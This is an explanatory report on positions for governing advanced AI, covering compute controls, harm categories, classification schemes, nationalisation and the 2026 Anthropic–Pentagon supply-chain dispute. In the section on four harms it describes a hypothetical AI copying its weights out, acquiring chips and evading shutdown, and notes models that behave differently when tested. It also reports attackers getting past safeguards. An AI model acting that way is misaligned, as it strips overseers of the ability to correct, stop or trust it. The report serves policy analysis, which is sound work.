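# Positions on governing advanced AI, from state control to bottom-up adaptive regulation

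## What is being governed, and what makes it hard?

The governance of advanced AI is the set of laws, institutions, norms and company policies that shape how people develop, release and use the most capable AI systems. At one end of the range of proposals, governments would own or direct the development of these systems, or agree by treaty to stop it until developers can show that continuing is safe. At the other end, private developers would release what they build, and lawmakers would adjust the rules as harms appear. Other proposals fall in between, with binding national rules of varying strictness. Each proposal depends on assumptions about what a government can control, what could go wrong, and how much a regulator can know in advance.

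### How a frontier model comes about

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with advice from more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time, and the term "frontier AI" also covers the few developers able to train one. A model loses the frontier label when stronger ones appear, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

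Building an advanced AI system takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power ("compute"). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into development and deployment. Developers first design a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. They then train it. The network makes predictions about a huge body of data, such as which word comes next in a text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training uses more compute than any other part of development, and engineers measure that compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps on a chip. Developers usually then fine-tune the model by training it further on selected material or on human ratings of its answers. The result is a file of weights. To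 use the model, someone loads that file onto chips and runs it, which is called inference.

Developers spend heavily on compute because training with more of it has tended to reduce models' prediction error. The error has tended to follow a power law, roughly L = aC^(−b), where L is the error, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants fitted to past runs. Under such a law, each cut of a given percentage in the error requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every six months. The computation that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so better chips explain only part of this growth, and developers also bought many more chips.

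The power law predicts a model's overall error but is a poor guide to particular skills. Performance on a single task can jump without warning, although some researchers attribute part of the suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring. A regulator who knows how much compute went into a model can therefore infer that it is probably capable, but much less about what it can do.

A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for abuse, refuse requests and withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter the model. These open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025). IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks Recommends Solutions*, which summarises the 2026 assessment,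 notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. Safeguards on closed models can also fail, and in tests described in the 2025 update, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past them about half the time.

### Where control can take hold

Chips are the easiest of these ingredients to police, and Sastry and colleagues give four reasons. First, large clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, of the kind Amazon's cloud business announced in 2023, needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling (10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips), so it requires permits, power contracts and a large building. Second, chips are excludable, because whoever holds them can cut a user off. Third, anyone can count them and measure their speed. Fourth, very few firms can make them. This is why some legislators, including the European Union's, have attached duties to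 models above a set amount of training compute.

Data and algorithms are harder to control than physical goods. Once someone has published an algorithm, others can copy it for almost nothing. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

Weights are harder to control. A single developer keeps them secret until release, after which anyone can copy them like any other file. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that argues for halting frontier development, writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. He adds that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. Ordinary training also leaves copies of the weights across many chips and in many saved checkpoints, and nobody yet knows how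 to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Control is therefore much easier before training finishes than once a dangerous model exists.

Even training compute is becoming a weaker means of control. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points to models that gain ability at inference by reasoning longer or sampling many answers, software that turns a modest model into a capable agent by giving it tools and memory, and compression that fits strong models onto consumer hardware. In his illustration, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference at inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can also save compute by distilling a strong model's abilities into a smaller one or by fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the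 compute used in its original training.

How much this matters is debatable. Barnett notes that if dangerous amounts of inference need large clusters, those clusters may already be monitored. Ansari himself would keep training compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. On present evidence, it works tolerably as a filter but could not be the sole basis for a system of control.

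### Four harms

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, identify four kinds of catastrophe that governance might prevent. Both work at MIRI, and they think the current course is highly likely to end in catastrophe, including human extinction. Their list is useful even to readers who think this is far less likely, because the proposals differ in which of the four kinds they mainly address.

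*Misuse* means using AI, deliberately or carelessly, in ways that cause grave damage. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, criminals already use general-purpose models in cyberattacks, and underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs. Barnett and Scher fear the same pattern with biological weapons, where one successful attack could kill far more people. Proliferation is the spread of such a capability to more people through open release, theft or cheaper training.

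*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The expected cause is a failure of alignment, the work of making a system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, a system might copy its weights to outside servers, acquire more chips and work around each attempt to shut it down. Barnett grants that some systems with these abilities might spread widely and do little harm. For dangerous ones, he cites a RAND study that considered electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, but he doubts that even these extreme measures would be certain to work. No catastrophic escape of this kind has happened. There is weaker evidence relevant to the risk, because some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which makes safety tests less informative.

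The third harm is *war between great powers*. Suppose one government concludes that a rival's next model will give that rival a decisive military advantage. It sabotages the data centre where the model is being trained, the rival retaliates, and the two escalate. Fear of the model can start this conflict even if the model never malfunctions or does not exist yet.

*Concentration of power* covers both the entrenchment of power and its abuse. Barnett and Scher are concerned with the extreme case, a stable worldwide authoritarian regime that AI makes impossible to dislodge. The documented cases are much smaller. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, an automated search for mistaken social security payments, issued so many false demands that the government had to rescind 400,000 of them. Robodebt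 is a modest example of a state using automated decisions against people who had little means of resisting them, though it was not a frontier model and nobody used it to seize power.

Another list, summarised by IISD, includes systemic risks such as labour market disruption and the erosion of human autonomy, which the four harms largely omit. Reducing one of the four can also mean accepting more of another. Barnett and Scher judge that if the US government raced to build advanced AI first, the risk of misuse would be low, because few people would have access to the models, but the other three risks would be high.

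### Rules before and after harm

A licensing rule forbids an activity until a public authority approves it, and a ban forbids it altogether. Lawyers call these rules *ex ante* because they apply before anyone has been harmed. *Ex post* rules apply after a problem has appeared. Under liability, a court makes the developer pay for damage, which gives developers a reason to take care beforehand. A recall requires a maker to withdraw or repair a product after a defect is found. A major advantage of *ex post* rules is that officials don't have to predict which products will cause harm, and harmless products don't have to wait for permission.

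Liability requires that someone can trace the harm and that the responsible party can pay for it. For example, if a developer worth $100 billion ran a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $10 billion. A court can take no more than the company has, so the developer's expected payment would be at most $100 million, a hundredth of the expected damage. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore give it far too little reason for caution. Recall has a different weakness. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

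Irreversible harm makes both problems acute. Governments can wait to learn which rule would work if the damage done in the meantime can be undone, but otherwise they learn too late. Barnett assesses the reversibility of 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including training a catastrophically dangerous model and releasing its weights, and six as difficult. The four he considers reversible are mostly political, such as lobbying by AI companies or a state's refusal of inspections. These ratings are one author's judgements and he offers no measurements for them, though it is fairly obvious that the release of weights is hard to reverse.

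Without limits, the argument would apply to almost any new technology, because almost any could conceivably do permanent harm. Sastry and colleagues, who favour using compute to govern AI, would restrict compute-based controls to risks that justify action in advance and would leave small-scale computing alone. They also warn that monitoring chip use can expose private and commercial information, and that compute-based controls can concentrate power. A rule against one of the four harms may therefore make another worse.

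### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge set out the standard version of the timing problem. Early on, when a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By then the technology is entrenched, because people have reorganised their work around it, firms have sunk money into it, and those who profit from it have learned to defend it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

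Collingridge thought technology could still be controlled, mainly by choosing technologies that societies could correct cheaply after a mistake and by keeping several options open, rather than by forecasting better. On this view, a system of many small units is easier to change than a few enormous ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI fits this advice badly because its chips are concentrated in a few vast data centres. That concentration makes inspection practical, but it also ties up capital in a way that makes changing course hard.

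Since 1980, societies have managed technological risks better than the dilemma suggests. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* separates what society knows about a risk from its capacity to act, and finds that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road and reduced their emissions later, which worked because the pollutants were familiar and the damage did not suddenly become permanent. In civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers could not calculate every path to disaster, but a small number of competent operators built in many layers of protection. Early work on recombinant DNA went ahead after a moratorium and new laboratory rules, though Parson notes that the scientists may have judged the risk well or may have been lucky.

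Parson places AI among the hard cases, as a loosely defined collection of capabilities whose risks depend on how people choose to use them. He was writing before frontier models existed, and they complicate his verdict. Training one resembles running a reactor, because it is expensive and happens at a few sites with identifiable operators. Published weights are closer to the $200 gene-editing kits that worried him, which thousands of hobbyists could use at home. For capabilities this dispersed, he saw only two broad options, to intervene earlier in research or to give up and hope. Because early controls would be based on limited knowledge, he would make them easy to tighten or loosen and give technical bodies more authority, which would somewhat reduce democratic accountability.

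### Where the positions divide

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, traces disagreements over strategy to differing views about the technology, who will build it and when governance can work. The proposals discussed here differ mainly on three questions.

Whether to wait for evidence before governing AI depends on how bad the harm could be and whether anyone could reverse it. Waiting is reasonable for someone who expects fraud and faulty software, but not for someone who expects extinction.

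Advanced AI is hard to govern partly because it is unclear whether anyone can restrain rival states. Tallberg and colleagues describe the danger of a regulatory race to the bottom, in which states with laxer rules gain an edge and others loosen their own rules in response. If that pressure is irresistible, a country that stops development alone gives up its lead and may not make the world safer. Much more governance becomes possible if states can check on each other.

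Regulators can correct rules as they go only if warnings arrive while correction is still possible. Barnett argues that AI offers no clear sign before the point of no return, so governments should act early. Parson's account of cars and aircraft gives some reason for more confidence that regulators can learn in time, at least where the first failures are small enough to survive.

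## How have the proposals been classified?

People who write about strategy for advanced AI have no agreed names for the options, and the AI Futures Project complains in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that the field "lacks a shared vocabulary". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people.) Writers often borrow the names of famous institutions, proposing a Manhattan Project for AI, after the wartime American bomb programme, or a CERN for AI, after the European physics laboratory funded jointly by many states. These names leave much unspecified, including what everyone outside the project would be allowed to build.

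Several researchers have sorted the proposals into categories. Their schemes share some categories, but each sorts by a different principle, and a position that has its own category in one scheme can be indistinguishable from others in another.

### Strategies and scenarios

One simple scheme distinguishes three strategies by how many actors end up with the most advanced AI. Under *Cooperative Development*, several developers keep building under national and international rules. Supporters expect dangerous capabilities to spread eventually, so they want careful developers to use their lead to prepare defences, such as stronger cybersecurity and protection against engineered diseases. Under *Strategic Advantage*, one state or a small group of allies takes control of its AI companies, formally or in practice, and tries to reach advanced AI before its rivals. Under a *Global Moratorium*, countries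 jointly slow or stop development above some level of capability, to gain time to research alignment and build institutions.

Cooperative Development is by far the broadest of these categories. It includes defensive acceleration, in which private firms develop protective technology with little central direction. It also includes some forms of soft nationalisation, in which a government works closely with a few favoured developers without taking them over. People whose views fall in this category can disagree about almost everything in AI regulation, including whether a developer should need a licence.

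Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios, sorted by how states respond to advanced AI and what, if anything, holds development back. In *Off Switch and Halt*, governments build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world (the Off Switch) and later use them to stop it, possibly for decades (the Halt). A government could support an Off Switch without having decided that a Halt is necessary. In the *US National Project*, the American government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide. *Light-Touch* is close to the present arrangement, in which private companies build AI and governments intervene little. In *Threat of Sabotage*, great powers keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to interfere with any rival project that goes too far. Barnett and Scher compare this scenario to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,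 a form of deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

The Halt corresponds closely to the Global Moratorium, and the US National Project is an American version of Strategic Advantage. Threat of Sabotage has no equivalent in the three-way scheme, since development slows without an agreement or a winner. Cooperative Development has no exact equivalent among the four scenarios. Light-Touch covers private development with limited intervention, so a country where private firms build frontier models under strict licensing does not clearly fit any of the four.

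Barnett and Scher also advocate one of their own categories, an Off Switch leading to a Halt, and call the other three courses "reckless and dangerous". They attribute this judgement to MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not the whole institute. Their preference probably affects how they drew the categories. They based the scenarios partly on other people's writing and acknowledge that they may have misrepresented some of it. Light-Touch is affected most, because they describe it mainly by how little the government does. A defender would more likely describe it by what it contains, such as liability, competition and quick correction of mistakes. They add that they have seen no credible account of how Light-Touch could remain stable. Barnett and Scher call all four scenarios illustrative and expect reality to be a mix of them.

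### Who enforces the rules, and at what stage

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) draws on the history of earlier technologies, especially nuclear weapons, to classify forms of governance by who enforces the rules and the stage at which they take effect. It distinguishes three enforcers and three stages (development, proliferation, and deployment or use), which gives nine combinations.

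| Stage | Enforced below the state | Enforced by states | Enforced above the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Asilomar: researchers agree limits on their own work | National verification: states cap the technology and penalise states that do not | International verification: an agency monitors development and can ensure compliance |
| Proliferation | Publication norms: professions limit what they share | Non-proliferation regime: a club of states withholds the technology from others | International monopoly: one body holds the technology and keeps others out |
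| Deployment | Soft law: experts spread good practice | National standards: states set rules or require licences for use | International regulation: an international organisation sets rules for use |

The Asilomar cell is named after the 1975 conference in California where biologists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA research. The examples of national standards include the European Union's AI Act, and the examples of an international monopoly include a CERN for AI.

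The choice of enforcer depends on developers' incentives. Professional norms can be enough when everyone gains from following the same practice and only has to agree on which one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer gains by cutting corners whatever the others do, so norms tend to collapse and someone with the power to punish has to step in. Emery-Xu and colleagues think competition over AI will often be a prisoner's dilemma, so they expect professional self-governance to fail for the most powerful systems.

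Which stage people want to regulate depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Early control gives more chances to catch a problem, so people who fear AI most tend to want limits on development. Another reason for early control is that few actors can train a frontier model. A developer that is confident of winning a race may want weaker rules, or rules that mainly keep newcomers out.

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider only four arrangements potentially viable for military uses of AI by states. These are a non-proliferation regime with agreed norms of use, verified limits on development, an international monopoly, and hegemony, in which one actor gains a lead that no other can close. Hegemony is not in any of the nine cells, presumably because it results when nobody governs the leader. Verified limits fall into two cells, depending on whether states or an international agency enforces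 them.

That split shows a limitation of sorting proposals by who enforces them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds most of the world's countries, yet its regime belongs in the middle column because states enforce it. A halt to AI development could fall in the middle or right-hand column, depending on who enforced it, even if it bound the same countries to the same limits. The historical examples also fit the grid loosely. It gives the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for national verification, although Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the convention has no verification provisions.

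### What each proposal takes for granted

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a different approach. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, look for the assumptions behind a proposal, meaning the conditions that must hold if it is to work. They ask three questions:

- Which risks are important to reduce, and who should have primary oversight of frontier AI?
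- Who receives the tasks, and are those people or bodies able to carry them out?
- Would the proposed tools achieve the proposal's aims?

They used these questions to classify five American proposals. One is OpenAI's 2023 account of its approach to frontier risk. *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023) comes from the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) comes from 24 scholars at universities, research institutes and companies. The other two come from legislators. SB 1047 was a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, and four US senators wrote the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024).

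Despite their different origins, all five proposals depend on standards or frameworks for managing risk and need developers to share information with governments and users. Four give governments the main responsibility for oversight, while OpenAI's leaves it with the company. Four assume that there are outside auditors with the skill and access to examine AI systems, and four assume that government has enough technical staff for work such as setting standards.

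This agreement may not be reassuring, because four of the five proposals would be hard to carry out if capable auditors did not exist. Narayanan and colleagues note that auditors often lack independence, that audit standards are often poorly scoped, and that the United States is short of technical talent. Something that many plans need is a good target for early government spending, because the money will be useful whichever of those plans the government later adopts.

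The five proposals differ much more over techniques. Only two or three assume that developers can prevent the theft of models, that watermarks on AI output are effective, that investigators can trace harm back to an AI system, or that monitoring compute use works. Four assume that someone can identify and track frontier risks before they turn into harm. The exception, *Zero Trust AI Governance*, concentrates on consumer protection and civil rights, where much of the harm is already familiar. Only OpenAI's proposal treats release as the best stage for managing risk, and only SB 1047 assumes that developers can shut a model down completely.

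This kind of analysis can separate proposals that other schemes would group together. *Frontier AI Regulation* and SB 1047 both called for government oversight to prevent catastrophic harm, but only the paper proposed licences, and only the bill required reports from firms that supply compute.

The sample is small, entirely American and a little old. An assumption counts as shared if just two proposals make it, and when a proposal does not mention a point, its authors may still agree with it. A bigger limitation is that Narayanan and colleagues chose proposals that recommend concrete actions for governing AI, so a group that wants no new rules for AI is unlikely to have qualified. Their finding that most proposals rely on government oversight therefore partly reflects which proposals they studied.

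### A check from political ideals

The schemes so far come mostly from people concerned with catastrophic risk or national security. In the Atlantic Council's *Five AI management strategies*, O'Hara and Hall regard existential threats as speculative and sort AI strategies by the ideal behind each. They adapt their scheme from *Four Internets*, their 2021 book on how competing ideals shaped control of the internet.

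*Open* strategies aim for shared innovation for the public good. *Bourgeois* strategies make the benefits of AI conditional on rights and civility. *Paternal* strategies forbid particular outcomes, and *Commercial* strategies leave markets and investors to find what is profitable. *Hacking* strategies use the software to challenge authority. Governments can combine several of these strategies.

Comparing this list with the others shows a weakness in Light-Touch, which is a leftover category for whatever doesn't involve the stronger forms of state action. Open, Commercial and Hacking strategies are all fairly compatible with having few government rules, but their supporters want different things. A volunteer who publishes model weights and a company that sells access to a closed model may both oppose licensing, but they would probably disagree about whether anyone should publish the weights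 of a frontier model. For proliferation, that disagreement matters at least as much as their view of licensing.

O'Hara and Hall also ask whether AI is the right thing to regulate at all, a question mostly missing from the other schemes. Disinformation, for example, existed before AI, so rules aimed only at AI would not remove it. Someone who thinks AI is the wrong target might support strict laws against fraud and no special law for frontier models.

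Their scheme also has large gaps. It sets aside existential threats and has no category for a halt to AI development. The closest ideal, Paternal, concerns what AI applications do, not whether anyone may train a model. A state racing for military advantage doesn't fit any of the five ideals well either.

### Where the schemes agree and what they miss

The three-way scheme, the four scenarios and the nine cells all include some form of collective limit on development and the possibility that one state pulls ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the latter hegemony and treat it as an outcome, while others treat it as a plan. The classifications differ most on private development under national law. This is a problem because most frontier AI work takes place in private companies, and legislators most often face the choice between kinds of national rule.

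Private regulators fit poorly into both classifications. These are firms or non-profits that write rules for developers and check compliance, work that a government delegates to them and supervises. The three-way scheme can place them only in Cooperative Development, next to licensing by a state agency. In the nine-cell scheme, they fall between two columns, because Emery-Xu and colleagues' left-hand column relies on social and professional sanctions, whereas a private regulator would have legal backing.

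Older academic schemes cover private action in more detail. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a list by Veale and colleagues (2023) of six forms of commitment: ethical codes and councils, industry self-governance, contracts and licensing, standards, international agreements, and domestic regulation that reaches abroad. Several of these clearly include private action. But the list sorts commitments by instrument rather than aim, so an international agreement to set up a joint laboratory would fall in the same category as one to close every laboratory.

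*Advanced AI Governance* instead classifies lines of research. One line clarifies the problem and another identifies the available options, so a supporter of a halt and a supporter of a national project could easily be working on the same one.

### Why a single line misleads

All these positions can be arranged on one line from more state control to less, which works for the narrow purpose of measuring how far a state directs its developers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) treats government control over AI development as a spectrum and examines the extreme end, where the US government has gathered the work into a single project under its direct control.

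Placing every position on a single line that measures state control would put some very different proposals close together. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips, check how their owners use them, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. This would require strong states with intrusive powers. A national AI project would also require a strong state, to secure laboratories, restrict exports and direct research.

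Yet supporters of a national project want to win the race to develop advanced AI, while supporters of the treaty want to stop it. Barnett and Scher observe that some of the same preparation would help with either, such as work on preventing the spread of AI technology and on measuring what different actors can do. The amount of state control in a proposal therefore indicates which tools a government needs, but not whether it intends to speed up development or stop it.

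Different positions at the other end of the line also get grouped together. The state is involved very little when a developer tests its models and withholds dangerous ones, but also when developers release what they like and the damage is repaired afterwards. These approaches differ in whether somebody looks for danger before release or only after people have been harmed.

### Three separate questions

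Three axes keep these differences apart: who builds the systems, when the rules apply, and whether the rules bind one country or many.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that there are only three alternatives for *who builds* advanced AI: big technology companies, national governments, or a project run by the United States and its allies. He expects a national project to be the most secure, because a government can impose strict checks on staff, buildings and networks, followed by the allied project and then the companies. He also thinks a national project would concentrate power and alarm other states. These three alternatives don't cover every proposal, because an international body could do the building, as in a CERN for AI, or nobody could build beyond a set limit, as in a halt.

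The axis *when rules apply* concerns the stage in a system's life at which a rule takes hold, which can be before training, before release, during use or after harm. This stage is separate from the order in which measures should come into force. Few proposals discuss that order, so Narayanan and colleagues left the timing of governance out of their guiding questions. A legislature could require accident reports this year and licences in three years, and the licence would still count as an early control on this axis because it applies before release.

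The *one country or many* axis records whom a rule formally binds, since counting everyone it affects would make nearly every American rule a global one. For example, American regulators can bar airlines that fall short of American safety standards from flying to the United States, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that such national decisions influence safety standards around the world.

The table places eight proposals on the three axes. The placements are interpretations made for this report, and some of the proposals' authors might dispute them.

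| Proposal | Who builds frontier systems | When the main rules apply | Whom they bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programme like the Manhattan Project, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged in 2024 | A national government, or firms working under it | During development, through state direction | One country |
| Belfield's four institutions | A US-led allied partnership of governments and firms | From training onwards, depending on compute | One country through domestic law, many through treaties |
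| CERN for AI, as an international monopoly | An international body | Before training, by keeping other builders out | Many countries |
| The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Nobody above the limit; existing developers below it | Before training | Many countries |
| *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* | Private companies | Before training (notification) and before release (licence) | One country |
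| SB 1047 | Private companies | From development onwards, with civil liability | One US state |
| *Zero Trust AI Governance* | Private companies | Throughout, but mostly after release | One country |
| OpenAI's 2023 approach | Private companies | Mostly at release | One company, by its own choice |

The Manhattan-style programme and the draft treaty now differ on every axis, which matches how their supporters see each other. The proposals in the last four rows all leave building to private companies, so they differ over timing and who would impose binding rules. SB 1047 is also hard to place in the third column. It would have been a single state's law, but it could have affected frontier AI far more widely because the leading American developers are in California.

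Every proposal in the table that binds many countries depends on checks between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that such proposals, including Belfield's, rely on technical mechanisms that do not yet exist to the standard required, such as meters on chips and privacy-preserving ways to verify what rivals are doing. Even a weak national law has some advantage because it can use existing courts and inspectors.

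No row in the table relies wholly on rules that apply after harm. Serious defenders of that position tend to argue against new rules and seldom draft a scheme that others can classify. *Zero Trust AI Governance* comes nearest in one respect, because it would begin by enforcing existing laws on discrimination, consumer protection and competition. But it would also add a good deal of new regulation and make companies prove that they comply at every stage.

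Threat of Sabotage does not fit the third axis. Each great power restrains its rivals, but none has accepted a rule, so nobody is bound in the ordinary sense. Private regulators fit all three axes but do not stand out on any of them. The builders are private companies, the rules could apply at any stage, and the rules would usually bind one country. This proposal is distinctive in who writes and checks the rules, which has to be judged separately.

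## What would state ownership or direction of frontier AI involve?

A government can own part of an AI developer, direct its work, or do both. Nationalisation means state ownership of AI developers or state operation of frontier development. Soft nationalisation stops short of that, using equity, contracts, security rules or emergency powers. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize their AI companies. By his broad definition, which also includes subsidies and export controls, soft nationalisation has already begun in countries as different as the United States and India.

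### Contracts and security rules

The state has the mildest form of control when it acts as a large customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. A contract lets officials decide what they will pay for and on what terms. Security rules go further, since they can cover who works on a model, how the company stores its weights and which countries may buy the chips. Barnett and Scher compare a developer in this position to a defence contractor, which largely runs itself while doing a lot of government business under special security requirements. The developer's managers still decide what to train and whom to sell to.

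A 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested how much power the government has as a customer. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, the mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic argued that such surveillance violates fundamental rights and that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons. It also said that, as far as it knew, the exceptions had not affected any government mission. TechRadar reported that Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic a deadline and threatened to label it a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it comply.

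Hegseth announced the label on 27 February 2026 and implied that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company. It replied that the law covered only the use of Claude in the department's contracts. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the official letter that followed had this narrower scope.

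Two courts then reached different results under different laws. During the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision in the other case in September. The vote was 2–1. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block work the department considered part of the contract. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but the test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

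On that reasoning, almost any built-in safeguard that a department dislikes could make its developer a supply chain risk. Seventeen former national security officials made this objection in a court filing, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also pointed out that Hegseth issued his formal determination four days after announcing its result. The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because a military can't depend on a tool that may refuse a task during an operation. But the Pentagon could have addressed that concern by buying from another company, whereas the label also stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

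Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reported Anthropic's request for a rehearing, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported the government's opposition on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Whatever the outcome, the label shut Claude out of one market but left Anthropic free to sell the same model, with the same restrictions, to everyone else.

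China's government has much tighter control over companies that it mostly doesn't own. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public an AI service capable of swaying opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities, and the service's output must reflect "core socialist values". Officials can therefore decide what a public chatbot may say without owning its developer. The measures exempt systems that aren't offered to the public, so they give officials less say over what a developer trains in private. An American company can also contest an official's demand in court with some chance of winning, as Anthropic did in California. A Chinese company has far less chance, so the strength of the courts may affect the state's power over AI more than ownership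 does.

### Minority shares

A state that buys or receives a small stake gets a share of the profits. Its other powers depend on the rights attached to the shares. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) describes two deals by the Trump administration, which converted federal grants to the chip maker Intel into a stake of roughly 10 percent and took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel. A golden share carries special powers over a company's decisions, whatever its size. Within months the administration had used its position to make U.S. Steel reopen a plant in Granite City, Illinois, according to The Nation (2026). A golden share in an AI developer might let officials block a merger, a move abroad or the release of a model, if its terms covered those things.

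AI companies themselves have shown interest in giving the public shares. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) relays a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first pitched the idea to President Trump in early 2025. The talks have centred on companies handing over shares voluntarily, with the returns going to public purposes such as payments to households. Trump described a plan in which the public would become "a partner with the companies". Kalash mentions a reported 5 percent stake in OpenAI and also cites reports from India that the government may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support.

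Kalash favours small stakes, but only if they are passive. A separate public fund would hold them, with few or no votes and no power over what a model may output, and the state would not promise to rescue the companies or exempt them from liability or competition law. The government could then decide how to spend the returns but almost nothing about AI. He adds that a company might like this arrangement because giving up a few percent could cost it less than strict regulation or a forced break-up later. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, claims that OpenAI and Anthropic want government involvement so that they can shift legal liabilities, including for copyright (Il Foglio, *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare*, 2026). Karp competes with them for some government business, so his account of their motives is not neutral.

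### Half of the shares

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take much larger stakes in AI companies. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets out a one-time 50 percent tax on their equity, paid in shares. The tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, and new companies would owe it when they reached that size. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI within 90 days.

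An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares. The president would nominate its seven members from a list Congress supplies, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could have more than four. The commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans and to push for policies that help them. Its mandate would cover worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Those goals often conflict, so the commissioners would have wide discretion.

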